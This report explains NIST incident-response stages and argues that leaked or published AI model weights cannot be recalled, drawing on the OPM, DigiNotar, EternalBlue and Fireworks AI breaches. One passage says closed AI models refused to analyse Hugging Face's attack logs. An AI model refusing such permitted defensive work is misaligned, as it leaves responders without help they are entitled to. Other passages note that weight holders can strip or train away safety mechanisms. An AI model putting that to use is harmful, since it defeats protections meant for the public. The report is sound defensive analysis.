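# Eradication and recovery in incident response, and AI model weights that cannot be recalled

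## Incident response, model weights and how weights get out

Incident response is the organised work of detecting, limiting, removing and recovering from a security incident, such as a break-in to a company's computers. In the United States, the standard guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It aims to remove the cause of an incident and return the affected systems to a state their owners can trust. Such a recovery may be impossible if the incident involves an AI developer's model weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model does. If a model turns out to be dangerous after many people have copied its weights, nobody can remove every copy.

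### Malware on an office network

Suppose an employee in an office of two hundred people opens an email attachment that carries malware, a program designed to steal data or do damage. The malware spreads to thirty other machines through an unsecured shared folder. The response team (a few of the firm's technicians, perhaps with hired specialists) works out which machines are infected and what the malware does on them.

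The next step is containment, which means stopping an incident from spreading or doing more damage. The team might unplug the infected machines, move them to a separate part of the network, or block traffic to the outside server from which the malware fetches its tools. Stopping the spread does not always prevent further damage, because some malware overwrites the hard drive once it loses its connection, as Souppaya and Scarfone (2013) warn in NIST's *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*.

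Eradication means removing the causes of the incident from the affected systems, including malware, stolen accounts and exploited flaws. In the office, the team has to secure the shared folder as well as delete the malware, or the same infection can return. Deleting the malware is often not enough, because some kinds are very hard to remove and damage the operating system. In that case the team wipes each machine, reinstalls its software and restores the data from a backup made before the infection. That backup is a known-good state, which is a configuration or copy of a system that the team trusts to be free of compromise and can restore.

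Recovery, the last stage, means returning the affected systems to normal operation and confirming that they work. According to the current NIST guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), recovery often takes weeks or months, whereas response and recovery together once took a day or two. The office still gets its network back, because the team could find the infected machines and had the authority to change them.

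### What model weights are

To run a language model, a program turns a user's text into numbers, combines them with the model's weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result into a prediction of the next fragment of text. It repeats this to produce a whole answer. The developer sets the weights during training by running huge amounts of text through the model and adjusting them little by little to improve its predictions. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce.

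Running a trained model takes its weights, a fairly short program that does the arithmetic, and computers with enough memory. It takes none of the training data and almost none of the money spent on training. For most published models the program is free to download too, so anyone who has the weights has, in practice, the model. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The computers are a bigger obstacle. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and adapt.

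An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. Users can reach a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, only through a service that its developer controls. People often call open-weight models "open source", but most of their developers keep back the training data and the training code. Access to closed models varies too, and some developers let customers adapt a model remotely without giving them the weights.

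A developer's options for responding to an incident depend on whether the model's weights have been downloaded. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, writes that the developer of a closed model can update its safety filters, cut off a user's access, monitor how people use the model, or shut the whole system down. The developer can do none of this with downloaded weights. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its closed model GPT-4o within days, after it made the model absurdly flattering. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts that model's downloads at more than three million a month from a single website. OpenAI can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it.

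People who hold a copy can also make a derivative model by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples), merging it with other models, or compressing it to run on cheaper machines. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that these people can remove safety mechanisms, connect the model to software tools so that it acts on its own, and pass the result on, all without the developer's knowledge.

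### Why developers publish weights

Developers give up this control for reasons that even critics of open release accept. Tse and colleagues sort the benefits into four groups. Outsiders can audit an open-weight model and check its developer's claims; researchers can study its internals, which some safety research requires; more people can build on it, adapt it and run it offline; and power over AI spreads beyond a few firms and countries. Bengio and colleagues give examples such as adapting a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and mention that users can keep sensitive data on their own devices. The Chinese company Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind Tse and colleagues' framework, publishes open-weight models and so has an interest in the matter. But *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, which opposes open release of the most capable systems, lists much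 the same benefits. Incident responders benefit as well. In July 2026 Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, found an intruder in its own systems, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole attack to an autonomous AI agent system. James (2026) reported in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* that closed models from Anthropic refused to analyse the attack logs, so the staff turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, which they could run on their own machines.

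### Three ways out

Model weights leave their developer's control through open release, accidental leak or theft. In this report, "released weights" means weights that have got out by any of these routes.

| Route | Who holds copies on the first day | Did anyone break a rule? | Is a hostile actor involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone who downloads the file, often without giving a name | No | Not in the release, though some downloaders may be hostile |
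| Accidental leak | Whoever found or received the file, and anyone they sent it to | Usually: an access agreement or an internal security rule | Not necessarily |
| Theft | The thief, and perhaps a sponsor or buyer | Yes, the law | Yes |

An open release distributes copies of the weights most widely, but it is not a security incident as NIST defines one. The definition, which Nelson and colleagues take from a US statute, covers events that endanger information or systems "without lawful authority" and events that violate the law or an organisation's policies. A developer that lawfully publishes its own weights does neither. If someone discovers a dangerous capability in the model a month later, there is no intruder to expel and no breach to investigate, so a response plan based on NIST's definition might never be activated. Users can still break rules after the release. Many open-weight licences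 forbid certain uses, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, doubt that developers can do much to enforce such terms. They cite allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models although the licence prohibited it.

A leak is a release the developer did not intend. An engineer might leave a storage folder open to the internet, or someone with legitimate access might pass the file on. The latter happened in 2023, when LLaMA weights that Meta had shared with approved researchers appeared on a public forum. The person who passes a file on may mean no harm and simply think it should be public. At first the developer may know some of the holders by name, because they are its own staff or partners, but it loses this advantage once someone posts the file publicly.

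Theft is the least publicly documented way for weights to get out. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although they think the weights of closed models are attractive targets for anyone from amateur hackers to governments. The absence of known cases is weak evidence that none has happened, because a thief who wants to use a model secretly has good reason not to publish it, and copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice.

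The nearest thing to a public case is the 2026 breach of Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. On October 6, Fireworks found unauthorized use of its internal credentials. The company first reported no sign that the intruders had reached customers' models or datasets, according to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, a Taiwanese news report. On November 9, it disclosed that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of accounts, as Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reported. By then, intruders had also got into its development machines through an outside cloud provider. Investigators traced the first break-in to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during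 October breaches*. None of the three accounts describes the theft of a finished model, let alone one from a leading laboratory, so the case is much less serious than the theft that worries Bengio and colleagues.

The Fireworks incident shows the limits of ordinary incident response. 林 lists what the company did: it revoked and replaced credentials, removed unnecessary privileges, closed off network routes and isolated the affected systems. These are much the same containment and eradication steps an office would take, and Fireworks needed to take them. But they only affect machines that Fireworks uses, so if the intruders took a copy of a customer's half-trained model, they still have it.

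Stolen weights can also be worse than published ones. A developer that plans an open release can prepare for it, for instance by removing dangerous material from the training data. Many of a closed model's protections are part of the service around it, such as filters that check requests and staff who watch for abuse, and these don't apply to a stolen copy. Only built-in safeguards, which are in the weights themselves, remain in the copy, and whoever holds the weights can try to train them away.

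### When the cause is a file

For incident response, a dangerous model is one that can add materially to serious harm, such as large cyberattacks or biological weapons. Most open-weight models are nowhere near that capable, so few warrant this concern. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, and that some of the ten most popular were about 400 times larger than others. Size is only a rough guide to capability, but a gap that large makes it hard to treat open-weight models as one class of risk. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to the narrow subset of models that come close to the best available in areas such as cyber offence and biology.

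The point at which a model becomes dangerous is a matter of judgement. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned it for harmful purposes to test how dangerous it could become, and reported that the results stayed below its threshold for high capability. Yet Zhang notes that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model o3 on one test of practical troubleshooting in biology. "Materially" also leaves open how much a release adds to what people could already do, which researchers call its marginal risk. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of open ones, so a capability that worries a closed developer today may soon appear in a model that anyone can download.

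Suppose a model of this kind has got out, and a response team tries to treat it like the infected office. The cause of the incident is a file, and copies of it are on machines in many countries. The team has no list of those machines and no authority over them, and many of their owners may have done nothing wrong. The developer's own servers may be in good order, and rebuilding them from a backup would not protect the hospital or water company that somebody later attacks with the model's help.

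A mitigation-only response reduces the harm from released weights without assuming that anyone can remove the copies. It replaces "remove the cause and restore" when the cause is a file held by unknown people. It has to name the actions that still reduce harm and the people who can take them, since the developer may not be one of them. It also has to give responders some way to judge whether those actions are working, because they will never have a clean system to confirm success.

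## How eradication and recovery work in the NIST guidance

NIST's incident response guidance is Special Publication 800-61, which is written for federal agencies but which other organisations may follow. The 2012 edition, Revision 2, describes response as a cycle of four phases. Revision 3, by Nelson and colleagues, replaced it in April 2025 and arranges the work differently. The steps for removing an intruder and restoring systems are nearly the same in both.

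### The four phases of Revision 2

Revision 2 of the NIST guidance names four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. During preparation, an organisation trains a response team and tries to limit the number of incidents. It also collects what the team will need to tell a healthy system from a compromised one: a list of critical machines, records of normal network activity, clean installation copies of its software, and cryptographic hashes of important files. A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one character of the file changes the code, so the team can detect tampering without reading the file.

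During detection and analysis, the team notices that something is wrong and works out what it is. It then contains the incident, eradicates its causes and recovers the affected systems. These activities overlap, and some incidents need no separate eradication because rebuilding a machine also removes whatever was on it.

Teams usually move back and forth between the phases. While deleting malware from one machine, for example, they may learn that it always leaves a file with a certain name, and go back to look for that file on the other machines. After the incident, the organisation reports on what caused it, what it cost and how to prevent another, and uses the report in its next round of preparation.

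### What Revision 3 changed

Nelson and colleagues explain that the old cycle suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and narrow, and a separate team could deal with them one by one. They treat response as part of an organisation's everyday management of security risk, because incidents are now frequent and do far more damage. They organise it by the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general catalogue of security goals. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident. Organisations should act on lessons as soon as they learn them, without waiting for a final report.

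Revision 3 contains less technical instruction than its predecessor. Nelson and colleagues say the details now change too often, and vary too much between organisations, for one fixed document to cover them. The revision instead gives a long list of outcomes, many with recommendations.

The NIST guidance defines eradication as "mitigating an incident's effects", which is milder than the word suggests, but the steps it lists are more demanding. Responders have to identify all the affected machines and services within the organisation so that they can remove both the intruder's way in and any persistence mechanism, meaning something left behind to keep or regain access, such as a hidden program that restarts with the computer.

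Recovery can mean restoring systems from clean backups, rebuilding them, replacing damaged files, installing security updates or changing passwords. If a very skilled intruder's methods are not fully known, Nelson and colleagues say it may be necessary to replace the hardware of every compromised system. Even hardware that still works may need replacing because its owner can no longer trust it.

Responders check backups for corruption and signs of compromise before using them, and check restored systems before returning them to service. The people responsible for each system confirm that it works. Someone then declares the end of recovery based on set criteria, and the team completes a report on what happened.

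*Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* (Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues, 2016), NIST's separate guide to this stage, describes recovery as a gradient because some systems are usually further along than others. It divides recovery into a tactical phase, in which staff carry out a plan written before the incident, and a strategic phase, in which the organisation uses what it has learned to make future incidents less likely and less harmful.

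### A ransomware case from detection to the declared end

Suppose a chain of clinics has 300 computers. At 4 a.m. on a Monday, its monitoring software raises an alert because a file server is rewriting thousands of files a minute. The technician on call finds the files unreadable and a note demanding payment. This is ransomware, malware that scrambles an organisation's files so the attacker can sell back the key. The clinics' response plan lists ransomware as an incident, so she declares one, and her manager puts one person in charge.

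The team disconnects the server at once and moves any machine with similar symptoms to an isolated part of the network. Nelson and colleagues mention the option of leaving the attacker connected for a while to learn more, but they warn that the attacker may use the delay to compromise other systems, and they tell teams to consult their lawyers before trying it.

Next, the team learns from the logs that the attacker got in twelve days earlier through a flaw in the device that lets staff work from home, took over an administrator's account, and installed a hidden program for getting back in. The team searches all 300 computers for that program and finds it on the 41 with scrambled files and on six others that seem to be working normally. If the team had repaired only the 41, the attacker could have returned through the other six.

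To eradicate the intrusion, the team now disables the administrator's account, fixes the flaw in the remote-access device, wipes all 47 machines and changes every password the attacker could have seen.

The newest backup is from Sunday night, when the attacker was already inside, so it may contain the hidden program too. The team therefore reinstalls the software from clean copies and restores only the patient records and appointments from the backup, after checking them. It restores the login system first, because nobody can use the other systems without it, then the patient records, then email. Doctors and receptionists confirm they can find their patients in the system, and the team watches the restored machines for unusual activity.

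Under the clinics' plan, recovery ends when the team has rebuilt or cleared every machine on the list, the person responsible for each system has approved it, and the team has monitored for two weeks without finding any trace of the attacker. The clinics meet all three criteria on the twenty-sixth day. The person in charge declares recovery over, and the team writes its report.

But the attacker had copied thousands of patient files before encrypting the originals, and posted them online on the ninth day. This is a common tactic, and Nelson and colleagues' example of a ransomware incident includes copying files. The clinics have their records back, but none of the work on the 47 machines removes the copies that strangers now have.

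### What the steps presuppose

The repair of the clinics' computers succeeded because four things were true. The steps in the NIST guidance depend on them, though the guidance does not list them as conditions.

- The team could list the affected systems. Nelson and colleagues recommend inventories of hardware, software and services that update automatically, and records of where data is kept. These should help to reveal equipment and software that staff use without the IT department's knowledge. Even so, they call working out the size of an incident one of the hardest parts of the job. If a team does it carelessly, the incident can continue indefinitely on machines nobody has checked.
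- The team had authority over those systems. An incident response policy should state who may confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment. An organisation can extend this authority by contract, for instance by letting its internet provider block an attack on its behalf. Organisations that merely share information about an attack are usually, in Nelson and colleagues' words, "peers without authority over each other".
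- A trusted copy existed. The clinics had clean installation files and a backup they could check. If the attacker had scrambled the backups as well, the team could still have removed the attacker and ended up with empty computers.
- The team could verify that it had finished. It could inspect each machine and compare the result with criteria written in advance. This depends on the list of affected systems, because nobody can check a machine that nobody knows about.

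Ordinary incidents often meet these conditions only in part. A firm may discover an old server that is not in its inventory, or lose a week of work because its last good backup was a week old. Recovery is then slower or less complete, which fits Bartock and colleagues' gradient well.

The theft of the patient files is a different kind of problem because it harms their confidentiality. Security specialists distinguish between the availability of information (its owner can get at it), its integrity (nobody has tampered with it) and its confidentiality (only the right people can see it). Nelson and colleagues write that backups can be particularly important for recovery when integrity or availability has suffered. They don't say this about confidentiality, since a backup does not remove the thief's copy. The definition of recovery that Bartock and colleagues quote from a US government plan also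 fits theft poorly. It calls for restoring "capabilities or services" that an attack has impaired, and a thief can copy a file without impairing any.

### Incidents that NIST classes as "Not Recoverable"

It would be easy to conclude that NIST assumes every incident can end as well as the repair of the clinics' computers did. Revision 2 shows otherwise. NIST tells response teams to prioritise incidents partly by how much effort recovery would take, and provides four categories:

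| Category | What the team can expect |
|---|---|
| Regular | It can predict the time to recovery and has the resources it needs |
| Supplemented | It can predict the time but needs additional resources |
| Extended | It cannot predict the time and needs outside help |
| Not Recoverable | Recovery is impossible |

NIST's example of a "Not Recoverable" incident is the theft and public posting of sensitive data, as happened to the clinics' patients. The US government's Federal Incident Notification Guidelines, which tell agencies how to report incidents, also use this category.

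According to NIST, a long response in these cases would waste limited resources unless it helped prevent a similar incident. The response team may pass part of the work to a more strategic team, which looks for ways to prevent future breaches and plans how to alert the people whose data was leaked. Only the alerts help with the data already posted, because they let people take steps to protect themselves.

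This advice sensibly describes who should take over, but it includes much less about what they should do in the months when strangers are using the data. A strategic team that took over an incident involving a dangerous model's weights would find little in Revision 2 about reducing the harm from them.

Revision 3 has no "Not Recoverable" category. It mentions recoverability once, in a list of example factors for deciding which incidents to handle first. Other factors in the list include the importance of the affected systems and the type of attacker. Revision 3 provides no scale for recoverability and does not mention handing unrecoverable cases to a strategic team.

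Other parts of the document keep some of the old approach. Nelson and colleagues list four general responses to a risk, which are to accept it, mitigate it, share some of its consequences with another party, or avoid it. They also tell organisations recovering from a data breach to follow their procedures for notifying people. An organisation can still conclude that an incident is unrecoverable, but it has to write its own rules for what to do next. The omission is weak evidence that NIST changed its mind, since the rewrite also removed a lot of other detail.

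### What Fireworks could and could not undo

The Fireworks AI breach of October 2026 was only partly recoverable. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, summarises the company's security bulletin of November 9. It describes the attack as "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal the digital keys to AI services and resell the access while the victim is billed for the usage. On this account, the intruders wanted computing power, and customers' models may not have been their target.

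The work on Fireworks' own systems seems to have gone well. The company revoked credentials, isolated the affected systems, turned off some of the tools that let customers upload and download datasets, and moved certain training jobs to a more protected environment. According to 杨, Fireworks detected the second intrusion on October 24, the day it happened, and has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since October 25.

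It took much longer to establish what the intruders had reached. Notion's notice *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) gives a timeline. Notion makes workplace software and used Fireworks to run AI models. On November 2, Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks by the next morning, and on November 4 it deleted everything it had stored there. Two days later, Fireworks warned that the intruders might also have accessed customer data. On November 8, Fireworks confirmed the final dataset, which included transcripts of conversations with Notion's AI assistant. Notion says that the incident affected fewer than 1% of its customers' workspaces, and that most of the transcripts did not identify who had written them.

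Notion deleted its data eleven days after the second intrusion. The deletion protected the data from any later intruder but could not affect what earlier ones had seen. Notion told affected customers to treat the data as exposed and to replace any passwords they had typed into the assistant, which would make the old passwords useless to a thief. Customers had no similar way to protect the conversations that had been exposed.

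The incomplete models are harder to assess. Greig writes that the hackers "stole" data, and 杨 writes in headings that model weights leaked. In the passages that Greig and Claims Journal quote, Fireworks says more cautiously that the breach "impacted" the models and datasets of a limited number of accounts. Someone who can open a file can usually copy it, but access does not prove that anyone did. The owner of a half-trained model may never find out whether it was copied, so it is prudent to assume that it was.

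### Why a lawful release may not count as an incident

NIST's definition of an incident comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), which governs the security of US federal agencies' information. An event is an incident if it endangers, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, or if it breaks or threatens to break a law or policy. The Fireworks breach was plainly an incident, because intruders broke into computers they had no right to use. A lawful open release is harder to fit into NIST's framework, even if the model later proves much more dangerous than anything taken from Fireworks.

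Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights in March, and in June outside researchers discover that a little extra training makes the model very good at attacking water companies' control systems. The developer meant everyone to have the weights, so their confidentiality was never at stake. Nobody has tampered with the file on the developer's website, and anyone can still download it. The developer had the right to publish it and broke no law. The danger is to water companies, and the definition has no criterion for lawful acts that make attacks on other people easier.

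If someone then uses the model to attack a water company, the incident is the water company's. Its technicians can isolate their pumps and restore their software, but they have no authority over the model. The developer may have no incident to declare, because its own systems are fine.

There are ways around this, but none is entirely satisfactory. A lawyer might argue that an attacker who ignores the model's licence has violated an acceptable use policy. That would cover the attack but not the discovery in June, when there may still be time to prepare. If the developer has an internal rule against publishing models above a certain level of danger, the release might have violated a security policy. But it is debatable whether a release rule is a security policy and whether a developer can break one unknowingly.

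The developer could instead treat the discovery as a product flaw. Nelson and colleagues refer readers to separate NIST guidance on responding to vulnerabilities in released software. Software companies usually fix a flaw by issuing an update, which customers install to protect themselves. But someone who values a model for its ability to attack water companies has no reason to install an update that removes that ability.

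The simplest solution, which requires no change from Congress, is for the developer to write its own definition of an incident. Nelson and colleagues expect organisations to define incidents in their incident response policies and to declare them by their own criteria. A developer could add a sentence to its policy stating that the discovery of a dangerous capability in a model it has published counts as an incident, even if it published the model lawfully.

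That sentence would matter because, under Revision 3, an organisation carries out its response plan and coordinates with outside parties once it declares an incident. The plan covers when to notify regulators and the police. Without a declaration, a worried employee has to persuade colleagues to do these things one at a time. Under the current definition, if a thief had taken the same weights in March, the developer would have started the full plan on the day it noticed the theft, even if nobody yet knew that the model was dangerous.

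## Cyber incidents that already cannot be undone

Security teams dealt with irreversible losses long before anyone worried about AI models. When a theft falls into NIST's old "Not Recoverable" category, responders can still reduce the harm in three ways, although none of them deletes the stolen copies. Compensation, as used here, means warning the people exposed and paying for their protection or losses. Invalidation means making the stolen thing stop working, as when a bank cancels a card. Repair means fixing the flaw that a stolen tool exploits.

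### Compensation: the OPM breach

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on federal employees, discovered two thefts from its databases. According to OPM's *Cybersecurity Resource Center*, thieves took personnel records on 4.2 million people and background investigation records on 21.5 million, or about 22.1 million different people in all. The government investigates people's backgrounds before giving them sensitive jobs, and the forms ask about relatives, foreign travel, drug use and mental health treatment. About 1.8 million of those affected were not applicants themselves, but mostly applicants' spouses or partners. The intrusions had begun at least a year earlier, and most assessments linked them to China, according to Nextgov/FCW's *10 years after OPM data breach, identity protection benefits for affected feds* (2026).

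The stolen passwords that applicants had used to fill in their forms were easy to make useless, and OPM told people to change them wherever else they had used them. But people cannot change their family history or their fingerprints. In September 2015, OPM (2015) raised its count of people whose fingerprints had been stolen from 1.1 million to 5.6 million, after finding archived records it had not yet analysed. An office can replace a fingerprint lock with another kind, but a foreign intelligence service could still compare the stolen prints with those of a traveller using a false name. Federal experts thought the scope for misuse was limited at the time, though OPM warned that this could change as technology improved and promised to tell people if it did.

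That left the government to write to people and pay for their protection. About a tenth of the letters about background investigations came back undelivered, and OPM had to look for newer addresses. It offered credit monitoring, help with restoring a stolen identity, and insurance, but not to the relatives and references whose names and addresses merely appeared on someone's form. OPM reasoned that much of this information was public anyway.

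The cover first ran for three years and included up to $1 million of insurance. Congress later extended it to ten years and $5 million. OPM signed two contracts for the services, one worth $340 million and the other up to $416 million. People who had suffered financially could also claim from a $63 million legal settlement. According to Nextgov/FCW, the government paid only $4.8 million, to just over 5,000 people, and the rest went back to the Treasury.

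OPM planned to end the services on September 30, 2026. It had decided against an extension because the cost was too high for the few claims people were making. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, had already called the level of cover "likely unnecessary". That August, members of Congress proposed protection for life (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers propose giving 2015 OPM breach victims identity protection for life*). One of them, Senator Mark Warner, said of stolen information that "you don't get it back". A file on a junior employee may become more valuable if they later move into a sensitive post.

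The low number of claims is decent evidence that the thieves did not use the data for much ordinary fraud. It is not much evidence for or against espionage, because people whom a foreign service has quietly identified have no reason to claim on identity theft insurance. The programme may therefore have insured people mainly against a harm that these thieves were not trying to cause.

Warning and compensating victims would still be possible after a model's weights are released, with some difficulty. OPM knew whom to write to because their names were in the stolen files. A model's weights don't identify future victims, so a developer would have to warn types of organisation, such as water companies if the model is good at attacking their control systems. Such a warning could be very valuable if it arrived before the attacks. Compensation would be harder to arrange because someone would have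 to decide who pays, and a victim may be unable to prove which model an attacker used.

Neither measure makes the model less capable. Time may help more than it did with the OPM records, though. Stolen fingerprints still identify people ten years later, but a ten-year-old model would probably add little to what newer ones could do.

### Invalidation: the DigiNotar breach

When a browser connects to Gmail, it checks the site's certificate to confirm that the site belongs to Google. The certificate is a small file that a company called a certificate authority has signed with a secret key. Each browser has a list of trusted authorities and accepts a certificate if one of them signed it. DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that the Dutch government relied on for some of its own services.

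*Black Tulip*, the final report of the investigation (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), reconstructs the DigiNotar breach. An intruder got into the company's network on June 17, 2011, reached the servers that issued certificates on July 1, and created the first rogue certificate on July 10. A rogue certificate has a genuine signature but lets an impostor pass as someone else. On July 19 a routine test found certificates that did not match the company's records. DigiNotar revoked the ones it knew about, and by the end of the month its staff thought they had contained the incident.

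They had missed at least one certificate, which worked for any google.com address. In August, attackers used it to impersonate Google to roughly 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran. The attackers could probably intercept what those people sent to Google, including their passwords. The attack became public on August 28, when a Gmail user posted on a support forum about a warning in Chrome. Chrome is Google's own browser, and it ran an extra check on Google's certificates.

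DigiNotar could not revoke all the rogue certificates one at a time because nobody had a full list of them. Investigators identified 531, but there may have been more, because the intruder had tampered with the logs and the servers held serial numbers that matched nothing in the company's records.

The responders therefore listed the valid certificates instead. Many browsers ask the issuing authority whether a certificate is still valid, and from September 1 DigiNotar's server confirmed only those on the list. On September 3 the Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in the company, and most browser makers that still trusted it soon did the same. After that, an updated browser would reject any certificate from DigiNotar, including rogue ones that investigators had not found.

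Invalidation forced DigiNotar's legitimate customers to replace their certificates, though the Dutch tax administration kept some in use after the general revocation in November, with additional precautions. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on September 20. Invalidation did nothing about the messages and passwords that attackers had already collected. It also didn't protect users of every browser. Hoogstraaten and colleagues note that Internet Explorer 6, already old by then, did not check whether a certificate was still valid.

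The clinics' computers could be repaired partly because the responders had a complete list of them and authority over them. With the rogue certificates, responders had no complete list and no authority over the machines that held them, but invalidation still worked because a certificate is useful only if somebody else's browser accepts it. A stolen password is similar, since the website has to check it before letting anyone in.

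Model weights are useful for the calculations a computer can do with them, and a program can do those locally without an outside party confirming that the file is still valid. A developer could publish a program that required confirmation for each run, but anyone with the weights could remove that step or use a different program. A lock in the weights or the hardware might be harder to bypass, but the developer would have to build it in before the weights got out.

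Some people run models through an outside party, such as a cloud company, which can refuse to host a particular model. This is the closest equivalent to a browser maker dropping DigiNotar. A refusal has no effect on someone who owns enough computers to run the model themselves.

### Repair: the EternalBlue leak

EternalBlue is an exploit, a piece of software that takes advantage of a flaw in another program. The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed it to break into Windows computers through an old file-sharing feature. A group known as the Shadow Brokers published it along with other attack tools on April 14, 2017, the date given in *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. From then on, anyone could download the NSA's exploit.

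Microsoft had already fixed the flaw that EternalBlue exploited. The update came out on March 14, according to Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017). After the leak, Microsoft said in *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) that updates already covered most of the published exploits. It did not name who had reported the flaw. It is reasonable to guess that the NSA did, because the Shadow Brokers had listed their tools in January and the agency had reason to expect a leak, but neither account confirms this.

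Whoever was responsible, the early fix gave defenders a month of lead time, the time between learning of a dangerous capability and its becoming widely available. Most of them did not know how urgent the update was, because they often have critical updates to install and no exploit was public yet.

Criminals' use of EternalBlue became a worldwide emergency on May 12, when the ransomware WannaCry used the exploit to spread from one computer to the next. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 machines in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the UK's National Audit Office. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) gives a higher count of over 300,000 machines in 150 countries and puts the economic damage at around $4 billion.

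The attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services for England's National Health Service (NHS). Thirty-four of them had infected machines that staff could not use. Others shut down email and other systems as a precaution and went back to pen and paper. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

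The NHS's technology body had told organisations to install the update in March and again in April. Every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected had machines that lacked the update or ran a version of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, for which the update was available. The technology body could not order a hospital to install anything, and the Department of Health had no formal way to check which organisations had installed the update. The National Audit Office adds that properly managed firewalls would have protected even the machines without it.

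WannaCry might have done much more damage if its makers had not left a weakness in it. The malware tried to contact a certain web address, and it stopped locking computers once a security researcher activated that address on the evening of the attack. Defenders cannot plan on a mistake like that, and they could not stop a file of model weights this way because it does not contact any address.

Repair has a big advantage over invalidation as a response to released weights, because nobody has to control or find the copies. If a water company fixes a flaw in its control system, an attacker can no longer use that flaw, whether the attack comes from a person, an old exploit or a model running on a stranger's computer. But the possible victims have to do the work, and there may be very many of them.

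### How long EternalBlue stayed useful

The WannaCry attack came 59 days after the update. It was front-page news, which gave anyone responsible for a Windows network a strong reason to install the update that weekend. Yet on June 27, more than six weeks later, the malware NotPetya also used EternalBlue to spread. *Software is infrastructure* estimates that NotPetya caused over $10 billion of damage. It had other ways of spreading, so missing updates do not account for all of the damage.

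EternalBlue remained in use for years. SecurityWeek's *Free Scanner Finds 50,000 EternalBlue-Vulnerable Systems* describes a tool for administrators to check their own networks, which found the 50,000 systems in a few weeks of scans. About a year after WannaCry, the security company ESET recorded a spike in the exploit's use above the highest peaks of 2017, according to Windows Report's *Windows 10 is still vulnerable to EternalBlue, the stolen NSA exploit*. Trend Micro's *Putting the Eternal in EternalBlue* shows, from the company's own tracking, that malware using the exploit, including WannaCry, was still active in September 2019.

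In February 2022, almost five years after the update, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, and set an August 10 deadline for fixing it. That July, Kopriva (2022), in *EternalBlue 5 years after WannaCry and NotPetya*, counted 5,565 vulnerable computers reachable over the internet. Some were probably honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, but Kopriva thought that thousands of real machines would remain even if half the total were decoys. The count leaves out machines reachable only from inside an office network, which an intruder could attack after getting in some other way.

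These figures can't be combined into a single trend, because some count attacks and others count vulnerable machines. An attack that a security company detects may well have failed. But the figures do suggest that repairing the last machines takes years. A total of 5,565 is small next to the number of computers WannaCry hit in a day, so most owners evidently installed the update or replaced their machines. Some of the equipment involved is hard to update. Intruder's *CVE-2017-0144*, a security company's page on the flaw, lists the built-in software of several medical devices, including ultrasound scanners, among the affected products.

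Anyone planning for released weights should therefore expect well-run organisations to apply a fix within weeks and some others to take years, even when the fix is free and the danger is well known. The slower organisations will need protection that does not depend on the update, such as a firewall or disconnection from the internet.

### Where a model differs from an exploit

EternalBlue exploits one flaw, so it doesn't work on computers that have received the update fixing that flaw. If every owner had installed the update, the published copies would have been useless. Patching one flaw does not make a general AI model useless in this way, because someone can use the model to look for another flaw and to write a new exploit if it finds one. The same model might also help with fraud, or with biology, where there may be nothing to patch.

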